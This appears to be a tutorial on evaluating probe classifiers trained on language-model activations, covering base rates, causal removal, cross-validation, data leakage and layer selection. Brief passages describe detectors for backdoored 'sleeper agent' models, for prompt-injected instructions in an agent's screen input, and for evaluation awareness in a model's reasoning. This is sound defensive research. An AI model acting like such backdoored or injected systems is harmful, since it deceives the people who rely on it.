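# How to evaluate classifiers trained on neural network activations

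## What is a probe, and what is its score meant to show?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations to find out whether those activations carry information about some property of the input. The network itself stays fixed while the probe is trained. The property is called the probe's target, and it might be the emotion in a text, the part of speech of a word, or the truth of a statement.

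Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. A probe is a classifier that uses such a vector to predict a target, such as the text's topic or mood, which a person couldn't identify by looking at the numbers. The probe's score measures how good its predictions are on examples not used to train it.

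Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features of each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these classifiers to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.99 on the raw picture to 0.31 near the output. Language researchers had started similar work slightly earlier, and *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), traces the idea to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

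### How to build one

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 short texts, each with one of three labels. A class's base rate is its share of the examples.

| Label | Texts | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | 700 | 70% |
| anger | 200 | 20% |
| fear | 100 | 10% |

The numbers are made up, but class sizes can be uneven in real datasets too. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) collected emotional Reddit comments that the model Gemma-2-9B had classified correctly. Their classes ranged from 101 to 2,212 examples.

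The researcher runs the network on every text and stores the activations of one layer, which in this example are 4,096 numbers per token. Because texts differ in length, the researcher then has to reduce each text to one vector. One option is to keep only the last token's vector, because in a language model that reads from left to right, only the last token is computed with access to the whole text. The other is to average over the tokens. Choi and Weber average, and so do Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, who leave out padding and special tokens first. Both methods produce a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels.

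The classifier is usually a logistic regression. For a yes-or-no target, such as anger against everything else, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of 4,096 weights, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability of anger. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds everything up, adds b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text lies. With three classes there is one set of weights per class, and a function called softmax turns the three sums into probabilities that add up to 1. For the invented dataset that makes 3 × 4,096 + 3 = 12,291 numbers to learn from at most 1,000 texts.

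That imbalance is the reason for regularisation. With more dimensions than examples, a linear boundary can split the training examples into almost any two groups, including meaningless ones, and an unrestrained fit will push its weights ever higher in pursuit of a perfect split. So the training procedure minimises a sum of two parts:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for an anger text and 0 otherwise. The first part is summed over the training texts and grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part, the L2 penalty, grows with the squared size of the weights, so training makes a weight larger only if that reduces errors enough to offset the added penalty. A large λ shrinks the weights towards zero and the predictions towards the base rate, whereas a small λ lets the probe fit the quirks of individual texts. Many software packages use C = 1/λ instead,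 so a small C means a strong penalty. Khan and colleagues tried seven values of C between 0.001 and 1,000 and used separate validation data to choose among them.

Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a logistic regression is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution. This rules out an unlucky training run as the cause of a bad score.

### Hits, misses and base rates

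A confusion matrix compares the true labels with the predicted ones. Suppose a probe for harmful requests classifies 200 requests, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Predicted harmful | Predicted harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 15 | 5 |
| Truly harmless | 10 | 170 |

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is (15 + 170) / 200 = 92.5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 15 / 25 = 60%. Recall, the share of harmful requests that the probe flags, is 15 / 20 = 75%. With three classes, the matrix has three rows and three columns, and each class has its own precision and recall.

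The accuracy of 92.5% is only 2.5 points above the base rate. Since 90% of the requests are harmless, a program that calls everything harmless scores 90% with a recall of zero. In a real example, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT, an early language model, in *Amnesic Probing*. Their probe for named entities (such as people, places and organisations) reached 93.53%, and their probe for the start of a phrase reached 85.12%. Always guessing the most common label gives 86.09% for named entities and 59.25% for phrase starts, so the named-entity probe gained about 7 points over guessing, while the phrase-start probe gained about 26.

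### Three claims that one score has to carry

The most modest claim is that the target is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations. A good score on fresh examples supports this directly, at least for that network, layer and kind of data. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe on the speech model wav2vec2-base recovers the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy (recall averaged over all classes) and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores don't show that the speaker shapes the model's representation more than the sounds do. They measure how available the information is, and a small part of the representation may be enough to make it available. The same paper warns that a probe for grammatical categories may really be detecting which word is present. Sometimes the target is so plain from the wording of the input that a classifier without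 access to activations would do as well.

A stronger claim is that a simple function, usually a linear one, predicts the target. Researchers care about this because a successful linear probe suggests that the network has already separated out the property, whereas a more powerful probe might do the separating itself. The result can depend heavily on how the target is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying stones as white or black, and 99% when classifying them as "my stone" or "your stone". Anyone who had stopped at the first result would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

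A high linear score can mislead, just as a low one can. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly. The untrained network differed from a trained one on the reverse measurement, the share of the variation in the activations that the two numbers account for. That share was about 20% in the untrained network and, with suitable training, over 99%. Alain and Bengio had reported a similar probe result in 2016, when untrained layers cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A high linear score is therefore good evidence that a simple classifier can extract the target, but weak evidence that training has organised the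 network around it.

The third claim is that the network uses the information. Many readers infer this even when nobody claims it. The procedure above doesn't test it, because the researcher trains the probe after the network is finished and never feeds the probe's output back into the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time on questions that the model had answered wrongly.

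### Taking the information out

To test for use, one has to interfere with the network. Elazar and colleagues did this by deleting from BERT's activations whatever their probes could find. They trained a linear probe for a property and subtracted from every activation vector its component along the probe's direction, which in the case of a single direction amounts to

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Then they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They fed the cleaned vectors into BERT's final word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because removing many directions may do damage whichever ones are chosen. All figures are percentages.

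| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, untouched | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |

Removing part-of-speech information makes word prediction collapse. The random cut also does considerable harm, but much less. Removing information about phrase starts improves prediction very slightly. Probes could decode both properties well, and across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the network may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so their result concerns only the last step.

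If deleting the one direction that a probe found leaves a network's output unchanged, the network may still have needed the information, though the opposite is a common inference. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a network that stores the same value twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy makes the probe fail but leaves the second copy intact. In one of Jiang's networks, a freshly trained probe scored 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it. When Jiang instead removed up to 256 directions, one after another, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy at telling odd counts from even ones, while random removals of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that information about a text's language also survived removal. A retrained probe stayed above 99.7% even where the original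 probe had dropped almost to guessing.

Even when a property is completely removed at one layer, it may be decodable again at a later one. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), an erasure step removed all the information that linear probes could use to decode a galaxy's spatial extent. After the next attention step mixed information across positions again, spatial extent was nearly as decodable as before the erasure.

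The opposite error is to attribute damage to the loss of the property when it comes from the size of the deletion. Khan and colleagues derived eight emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models, and probes that used only these directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy. Deleting the directions lowered the models' own accuracy on the same task by more than 9 percentage points. But it also changed the activations far more than a random deletion did. When the two changes were matched in size, deleting the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than the random deletion. On a second dataset, of film reviews, no effect survived correction for multiple comparisons.

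Whether a network uses information that a probe can decode also depends on the network's task. Jiang trained small transformers to report how deeply nested a bracket is, and removing 32 depth directions reduced their above-chance accuracy by 83%. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained similar networks to predict the next bracket. A probe could decode depth from these networks too (its estimates correlated with true depth at about 0.67), but deleting depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by about 97 points. Further tests indicated that the depth directions help determine where attention goes, so it would be too strong to call them unused.

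### Understanding a network or building a detector

How much of this matters depends on what the probe is for. Some researchers want to learn what a network represents and how it works, and they can hardly avoid asking whether the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotion words and extracted a characteristic activation pattern for each word. Their main finding, reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), is that these patterns influence what the model does.

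Other people want a detector, which can work well even if it uses information that the network ignores. Barez and colleagues describe one for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. It used a single direction, computed from a handful of unrelated yes-and-no prompts, and a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The direction didn't explain the mechanism, which is fine for a detector. Deployed systems already use probes of this kind. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks, which combine separate classifiers with linear probes, and notes that such small classifiers take few resources to retrain when the underlying model changes.

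A detector has to pass other tests instead. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) names two for a probe that flags harmful requests. The first is whether the probe is worth having, since a classifier on the text alone may do as well, and the second is whether it still works once a new model replaces the one it was trained on. The base rate of harmful requests in deployment matters just as much. The made-up probe above raised a false alarm on 10 of 180 harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe's recall and false alarm rate stay the same, its precision falls from 60% to about 1.3%, or roughly 74 false alarms for every harmful request it catches.

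## How should the examples be divided for training and testing?

A probe's score is informative only if it comes from examples that were not used in training. This is true of any classifier, but it matters especially for probes because activation vectors often have more dimensions than there are training examples, which lets a linear boundary fit almost any labels.

The geometry is easiest to see on a flat sheet of paper. A straight line can divide three points in every possible way, provided the points don't all lie on one line. With the four corners of a square this fails, because no straight line has one pair of diagonally opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. In d dimensions the limit is d + 1 points. Suppose there are N points, N is at most d + 1, and the points are affinely independent, meaning that no point lies in the flat space through the others. Then the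 N equations

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ  (i = 1, …, N)

have a solution in w and b for any choice of y, since there are at least as many unknowns as equations. With y = +1 for anger and y = −1 for everything else, that solution is a probe that classifies every training text correctly.

The invented dataset has 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 texts, far below the limit of 4,097, so a linear boundary can fit the labels perfectly except in special cases, such as when two texts have identical activations but different labels. Even with 8,194 points in general position, twice the limit, a linear boundary can produce half of all possible yes-or-no labellings. The L2 penalty usually keeps the training score below 100%, but the score is still inflated by an unknown amount.

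*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates this with a linear probe that detects malicious instructions planted in what an AI agent reads on a screen. The probe's input had 107,520 dimensions. When trained on randomly shuffled labels, the probe still reached a ROC-AUC of 1.000 on the training examples, but it scored 0.492 on test examples with their true labels. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

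### From one split to many

The simplest remedy is a hold-out, in which the researcher sets aside 20% of the texts at random, trains the probe on the rest, and scores it once on the texts set aside. In the invented dataset, that leaves 800 texts for training and 200 for testing, of which about 20 express fear. If the probe finds 16 of those 20, its recall for fear is 80%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. A single hold-out therefore gives only a rough estimate of recall for a rare class.

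*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) distinguishes the bias of such an estimate from its variance. Bias is how far the average estimate, over many datasets and splits, is from the true performance. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one dataset or split to the next. The table applies this overview to the invented dataset.

| Scheme | Fits | Training texts per fit | Bias | Variance |
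|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out, 20% | 1 | 800 | somewhat pessimistic | high for rare classes |
| Five-fold | 5 | 800 | somewhat pessimistic | lower, since every text serves as a test |
| Stratified five-fold | 5 | 800 | somewhat pessimistic | usually lower again with uneven classes |
| Stratified five-fold, repeated ten times | 50 | 800 | somewhat pessimistic | little left from the choice of split |
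| Leave-one-out | 1,000 | 999 | very small | can be high |
| Grouped five-fold | 5 | about 800 | somewhat pessimistic for new groups | high if there are few groups |

The estimate is pessimistic because it comes from a probe trained on only some of the available data. A probe trained on 800 texts will usually do a little worse than the final one, which can use all 1,000.

In K-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the texts and divides them into K parts, called folds. The researcher trains a probe on K − 1 folds, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this with a new probe until each fold has been used for testing once. Every text then has exactly one prediction from a probe that wasn't trained on it. All 100 fear texts now count towards the recall for fear, and its standard error drops from about 9 points to about 4. This means fitting K probes instead of one, which takes little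 compute for logistic regression. Running the network takes more compute, but it happens only once per text because every fold uses the stored activations.

The result of K-fold cross-validation is the average score of K slightly different probes, so it describes the training procedure rather than any single probe. A researcher who needs a probe to use afterwards discards all K and trains a final one on the whole dataset.

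Plain k-fold leaves the class sizes in each fold to chance. A random fold of 200 texts will usually contain somewhere between 12 and 28 fear texts, and a random fold of 100 between 4 and 16. Stratified k-fold removes this variation by dealing out each class separately, like three packs of cards:

| | Five folds | Ten folds |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 800 | 900 |
| Neutral texts in each test fold | 140 | 70 |
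| Anger texts in each test fold | 40 | 20 |
| Fear texts in each test fold | 20 | 10 |
| Effect of one more missed fear text on that fold's recall | −5 points | −10 points |

Ten folds give the probe 100 more training texts, but the score on each fold varies more. Baygin and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten folds when the examples are independent. They note that a class can appear in every fold only if it has at least as many examples as there are folds. If the dataset had only seven fear texts, three of ten test folds would contain none, and recall for fear would be undefined in those folds.

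Their tutorial includes a constructed example with 120 cases, 20 of them positive. Over 20 random hold-outs of 15%, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Over 20 repetitions of stratified five-fold cross-validation, the standard deviation was 1.2 points. Stratification doesn't account for all of that difference, because each hold-out tested 18 cases and each repetition of cross-validation tested all 120. But the example shows how unreliable a single small hold-out may be. If only one of the 18 test cases is positive, accuracy can be 94.4%, but one case is too few to estimate recall well.

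Repeating k-fold or a hold-out split with a fresh shuffle each time, and averaging the scores, makes the result depend less on one particular partition. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.881 over 50 stratified 80/20 splits, for a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. Repetition doesn't add data, so it can't correct for the 100 fear texts being an unusual sample of fearful writing, if they are one.

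### Leave-one-out, and very small samples

Leave-one-out is k-fold cross-validation with as many folds as examples. With 1,000 texts, each probe trains on 999 and is tested on the remaining one, so the bias from training on too little data is tiny. But this requires 1,000 fits, and the probes are nearly identical, so their errors are strongly correlated and averaging over them removes less noise than if the errors were independent.

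Testing on one text at a time can also make ROC-AUC misleading. ROC-AUC compares the scores of texts from different classes, so it can't be computed on a single text, and the researcher has to pool the scores of all 1,000 probes. Suppose the activations contain no information about fear, and each probe outputs the share of fear texts in its training data. That share is 99/999, or 9.91%, when the held-out text is a fear text, and 100/999, or 10.01%, when it belongs to another class. Every fear text therefore gets a lower score than every other text, and the pooled ROC-AUC is 0 when it should be 0.5. Stratified folds avoid this because the training share of each class stays the same from fold to fold.

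Leaving out two examples at a time is another way round the problem, since one positive and one negative are the smallest test set on which ROC-AUC exists. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used leave-two-out when they had between 4 and 12 training examples. They trained probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with training sets of between 2 and 1,024 examples, and had to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty each time. Their scheme for this choice depended on the number of training examples, n:

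| Training examples | How they chose the settings | Fits for ten candidate settings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | score on the training examples themselves | 10 |
| 4 to 12 | leave-two-out, over all possible pairs | 60 to 660 |
| 13 to 128 | six-fold cross-validation | 60 |
| more than 128 | one 80/20 split | 10 |

Leaving out each pair of examples in turn takes a lot of computation, but it is practical when data are scarce, since 12 examples give only 66 pairs. With more than 128 examples, a single validation set is large enough to rank ten settings fairly well. With three or fewer, there are too few to set any aside for validation, so the choice of setting is close to a guess.

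Kantamneni and colleagues use this rule only to choose settings. The score they report always comes from a separate test set, which has at least 100 examples and averages 1,945. They had enough examples for this because they were simulating scarcity with large datasets. Someone who has only 12 labelled texts in total can copy the leave-two-out step but not the test set, so they won't have a trustworthy score.

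### When examples are related

All of these schemes assume that the examples are independent. Many probe datasets break this assumption because researchers build them from templates, paraphrase one prompt several times, or ask several questions about the same person.

Suppose the 1,000 invented texts describe 250 situations, each in four wordings. Under random five-fold cross-validation, more than 99% of test texts will have at least one other wording of the same situation in the training set. A probe can then score well by matching a text about a sinking ferry to other texts about that ferry, all labeled "fear", without learning anything about fear in general. The score measures how well the probe handles new wordings of familiar situations, but the researcher probably wants to know how well it handles new situations.

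Grouped k-fold prevents this by assigning whole situations to folds, so that all four wordings always stay together. It also makes visible how little independent data there is. Baygin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the effective sample size,

N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of examples per group and ρ is the correlation between examples in the same group. With m = 4 and a correlation of 0.6, the 1,000 texts are worth about 357 independent ones. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 250. The 100 fear texts come from only 25 situations, which makes five situations per test fold under five folds, and two or three under ten.

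Grouping can change a result a great deal. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares the two ways of splitting for detectors of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), using questions about scientists. With a random split, questions about the same scientist could fall on both sides. A small neural network trained on activations reached the following ROC-AUC:

| Model | Random split | All questions about a person kept together |
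|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| Mistral | 0.867 | 0.681 |
| Qwen | 0.863 | 0.713 |

Under the random split, this probe scored almost as high on Llama as a perturbation-based method (0.917). With grouping, the perturbation-based method's score fell by less than 0.01, while the probe's fell by 0.14. Leakage can therefore distort comparisons between methods as well as individual scores, because it inflates some methods' scores more than others.

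When related examples carry opposite labels, leakage can push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset in which each question appears twice, once with a conflict between the prompt and what the model has memorised, and once without. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe tended to give the test version the label of its near-copy, which was always wrong because the two had opposite labels. Accuracy at one layer rose from 24.4% to 56% after the split kept each pair together.

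*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both effects in one project. One probe used the difference between two replies' activations to predict which reply people preferred. The dataset contained every difference twice, once with each sign, and the probe was built to give opposite answers for the two copies. If it had learned the right answer for one copy in training, it therefore also got the other right in testing. It scored 84.5%, but only between 56.5% and 61.5% when the split kept the two copies together. The lower figures also differ in how the researchers shortened the texts and which activations they used, but not by enough to explain the drop. Another probe judged replies one at a time. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data with the opposite label, and accuracy was 21.75%.

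An unexpectedly low score is therefore as good a reason to look for leakage as an unexpectedly high one.

In other cases, grouping barely changes the scores. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, built 1,400 chains of arithmetic from 500 base problems and planted an error in an earlier step in 900 of them. They used probes to detect whether the context contained such an error. To check whether shared problems and templates had inflated the scores, they repeated the evaluation with all versions of a problem in the same fold. In all five models, the grouped ROC-AUC was within 0.003 of the stratified one.

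This is partly because every problem appears both with and without an error, so recognising the problem doesn't reveal the label. The scores were also above 0.99 to begin with, which leaves little room for inflation. However, the 500 problems came from only 12 template functions, so holding out a problem still leaves dozens with the same structure in training. Holding out whole templates would be a stricter test.

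It is hard to predict which of these cases a new dataset will resemble, and grouping requires only a column of identifiers. Choosing the right identifier is more difficult. Baygin and colleagues recommend grouping by whatever will be new when the classifier is in use. That means grouping by prompt if the detector will be used on new prompts, and by person if it will be used on new people, even if each person wrote many unrelated prompts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), for instance, keeps everything derived from one source question on the same side of the split.

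Some groups only show up in a search for duplicates. As a control, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares two models that differ only in the random, unrelated data used to fine-tune them. A probe should have found nothing, but stratified cross-validation gave a ROC-AUC close to 1.0 because some activation vectors were exact or near copies of one another and the copies were split across folds. The remedy was to treat each cluster of duplicates as a group.

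Mistakes in the code can have the same effect. *PRISM* (2026) audits the released code of a published probe that detects sentences in which a model's reasoning refers to a possible test. For 676 of the 1,370 test examples, the training data contained the other version of the same prompt. Of the 685 positive test examples, 194 also appeared word for word in the training data. These flaws made little difference to a classifier based on word counts, which scored 96.5% on the flawed split and 96.0% on a repaired one. They may raise the score of a probe more, since it has thousands of activations to fit.

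Grouping and stratification can be combined, as long as grouping takes priority. The splitting algorithm assigns whole groups to folds, keeping the class proportions about as even across folds as the groups allow. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* for text classifiers that predict which language model wrote a response. They kept all responses to a prompt in one fold and gave each fold a similar mix of the four prompt collections.

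### What must wait until after the split

Test examples can also influence a probe through the steps before training. Researchers often rescale each activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some also compress the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, or select the activations that correlate best with the label. If the calculations for any of these steps include the test examples, those examples have already affected the probe's input.

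The damage from running a step before the split depends mainly on whether the step uses the labels. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and faulty versions of the same five-fold procedure on up to 2,047 datasets. Rescaling before the split changed ROC-AUC by less than 0.001 on average, and running PCA before the split changed it by about 0.001. Using the labels to select features before the split added 0.018 on average when there was more than one feature for every ten examples, and up to 0.10 when there were about as many features as examples.

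Roth's datasets were ordinary tables with a median of 18 columns and about 1,900 rows. Roth expects the bias from rescaling to grow with the ratio of columns to rows, which is about 4 in the invented dataset and roughly 0.01 in Roth's median table. These experiments therefore don't establish that rescaling is also harmless for activations, though it may well be.

Selecting features before splitting the data is clearly risky in high dimensions. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 10,000 columns of pure noise and 60 random labels. A single noise column typically has a correlation of about 0.13 with the labels, positive or negative, but the strongest of 10,000 will reach about 0.5 by chance. If features are selected using all 60 examples, this chance correlation also holds in the test examples, because they were used in the selection, and accuracy is 93.3%. When features are selected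 separately within each training part, accuracy falls to 51.7%, about what random labels should give.

Copying rare examples to balance the classes is just as risky. To match the 700 neutral texts, a researcher might include each of the 100 fear texts seven times. If the researcher does this before the split, nearly every fear text in the test part will have an identical copy in training. In Roth's experiments, oversampling before the split inflated ROC-AUC by 0.247 on average with 50 examples and by 0.069 with 2,000.

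The safe order is to split before computing anything from the data:

```
give every text a group (its situation, prompt or person)
deal the groups into 5 folds, keeping class shares as even as possible

for each fold:
    test  = texts in this fold
    train = all other texts

    choose layer and penalty using train only
    fit the scaler on train
    fit PCA or select features on train, if used
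    balance the classes in train, if needed
    fit the probe on train

    apply the stored scaler and PCA or selection to test
    predict test and save the predictions

compute the score from the saved predictions
refit every step on all texts if a final probe is needed
```

Choosing the layer and penalty involves a second round of cross-validation inside the training part, known as nested cross-validation. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used stratified five-fold cross-validation to probe a speech recognition model for invented transcripts. They fitted the scaler only on the training part of each fold, then applied it unchanged to the validation fold and all test datasets.

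### Separability and deployment

Even flawless cross-validation estimates only how well a probe can separate the classes when its training and test examples come from the same dataset. A deployed detector lacks this advantage, because its developers must train it before they have labelled examples of the traffic it will face.

Suppose all the texts came from one film forum, and the fear texts were mostly about horror films. A probe could then detect fear from traces of horror-film vocabulary in the activations. Stratifying the folds or grouping the texts by situation wouldn't expose this shortcut, because it would work equally well in every fold. But it wouldn't help the probe detect fear in emails to a customer service department.

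In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked a probe's output while a model reasoned through a problem, then trained a further classifier on the shape of that curve to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. For some results they ran three-fold cross-validation within the evaluation data, which they call a "diagnostic upper bound on separability" and distinguish from the performance of a deployed system. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, a classifier trained on the harder MATH collection scored 18.7 points of ROC-AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) below one cross-validated within GSM8K. The loss was only 3.3 points when the classifier was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, so the size of the gap can't be guessed in advance.

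Separability may be the right thing to measure when a researcher wants to know whether the activations contain a property at all. For a detector, training on some datasets and testing on another is the closest substitute for testing it in deployment.

### Choosing a scheme

How to divide the examples depends more on the number of independent examples in the rarest class than on the total number of texts. If the texts come in groups, each group counts as one example. The thresholds below are rules of thumb based on the standard error of recall. At a true recall of 80%, that error is about 18 percentage points with 5 independent test examples, 6 points with 50, and 4 points with 100. To get 100 test examples of a class from a 20% hold-out, you need about 500 examples of that class.

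| Independent examples in the rarest class | Scheme |
|---|---|
| fewer than 5 | collect more data, or merge or drop the class |
| 5 to 50 | stratified five-fold, repeated at least ten times |
| 50 to 500 | stratified five-fold or ten-fold, repeated if fits are cheap |
| more than 500 | one stratified hold-out of 20% |

When examples are related, the grouped version of the scheme should replace the ordinary one. If the 1,000 invented texts are independent, the right choice with 100 fear texts is stratified five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation. If the texts are 250 situations in four wordings each, fear, the rarest class, has only 25 independent examples, and the right choice is stratified five-fold cross-validation, grouped by situation and repeated ten times.

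## How can a layer and settings be chosen without inflating the score?

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of a network is best for a probe, so they usually train a probe on each of many layers and compare the scores. If they compare scores on the test examples and report the highest, that score is too high on average, because each score depends partly on luck and luck has usually raised the highest one. The same bias affects any other setting chosen by test score, such as the regularization strength or the token position.

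### The best of 32 useless layers

Suppose the test set has 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and no layer contains any information about the target. Every probe then has a true ROC-AUC of 0.5, but the measured values scatter around it with a standard error of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)) = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.07 standard errors above the mean. The best of 32 independent layers should therefore score about 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62, and the chance that at least one layer exceeds 0.6 is about 75%.

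The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of layers and for a probe that detects fear in the invented dataset. That probe is tested either on a held-out 20% of the 1,000 texts or on all of them through cross-validation.

| Independent, uninformative layers | 50 positive, 50 negative | 20 fear, 180 other | 100 fear, 900 other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
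| 32 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The layers of a real network aren't independent. In most language models, each layer adds its output to what it received from the layer below, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to misjudge the same examples. If all 32 layers were identical, trying them all would be the same as trying one, and the expected best score would be 0.5. If the scores of any two layers have correlation ρ, the expected excess over 0.5 is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.8 lowers the expected best score from 0.62 to about 0.55. But neighbouring layers correlate more strongly than distant ones, so no single ρ fits every pair, and measuring the inflation is better than calculating it.

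When the activations do contain information about the target, the inflation depends on how much better one layer scores than the others. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the peak accuracy over 12 layers with the accuracy at a layer selected on other folds. The peak was 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task.

Choosing by test score can also distort a comparison between conditions. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise wrong medical answers in textbook prose, then tested them on the same content in three other styles, such as clinical notes. When they scored each style at the layer that did best on that style's test set, ROC-AUC fell by 0.095 on average. When they used the layer that was best for textbook prose, it fell by 0.160.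 Part of that difference may be real, since the best layer may vary with style, but choosing a layer separately for each style also gives chance more opportunity to raise the scores. Their main conclusion, that a change of dataset can cause a larger drop (0.21), holds either way.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation puts the choice of layer and settings inside the training part of every fold. Suppose the network has 32 layers and the researcher wants to try seven penalty strengths, which makes 224 combinations. With the invented dataset, the procedure is as follows:

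1. Divide the 1,000 texts into five stratified folds, keeping related texts together, and set one fold of 200 texts aside.
2. Divide the other 800 texts into five inner folds of 160 in the same way.
3. Cross-validate each combination on the inner folds, which takes five fits, and note its average score.
4. Train a new probe on all 800 texts with the combination that scored best.
5. Score this probe once on the 200 texts set aside.
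6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for each of the other outer folds, and average the five scores from step 5.

This takes 5 × (224 × 5 + 1) = 5,605 fits, and no text influences the choice of layer and settings for the probe that is scored on it. The chosen layer may well differ across the five outer folds, so the average score doesn't describe any particular layer. To get a final probe, the researcher runs steps 2 to 4 once more on all 1,000 texts.

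*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* used this method, with an inner loop that searched eight layers and five penalty strengths. Over the 50 outer splits, the inner loop selected layer 30 in 16, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in eight, and each of the other five layers at least twice. The choice varied so much because the layers performed almost equally well. In a separate comparison, their cross-validated scores all lay between 0.873 and 0.878.

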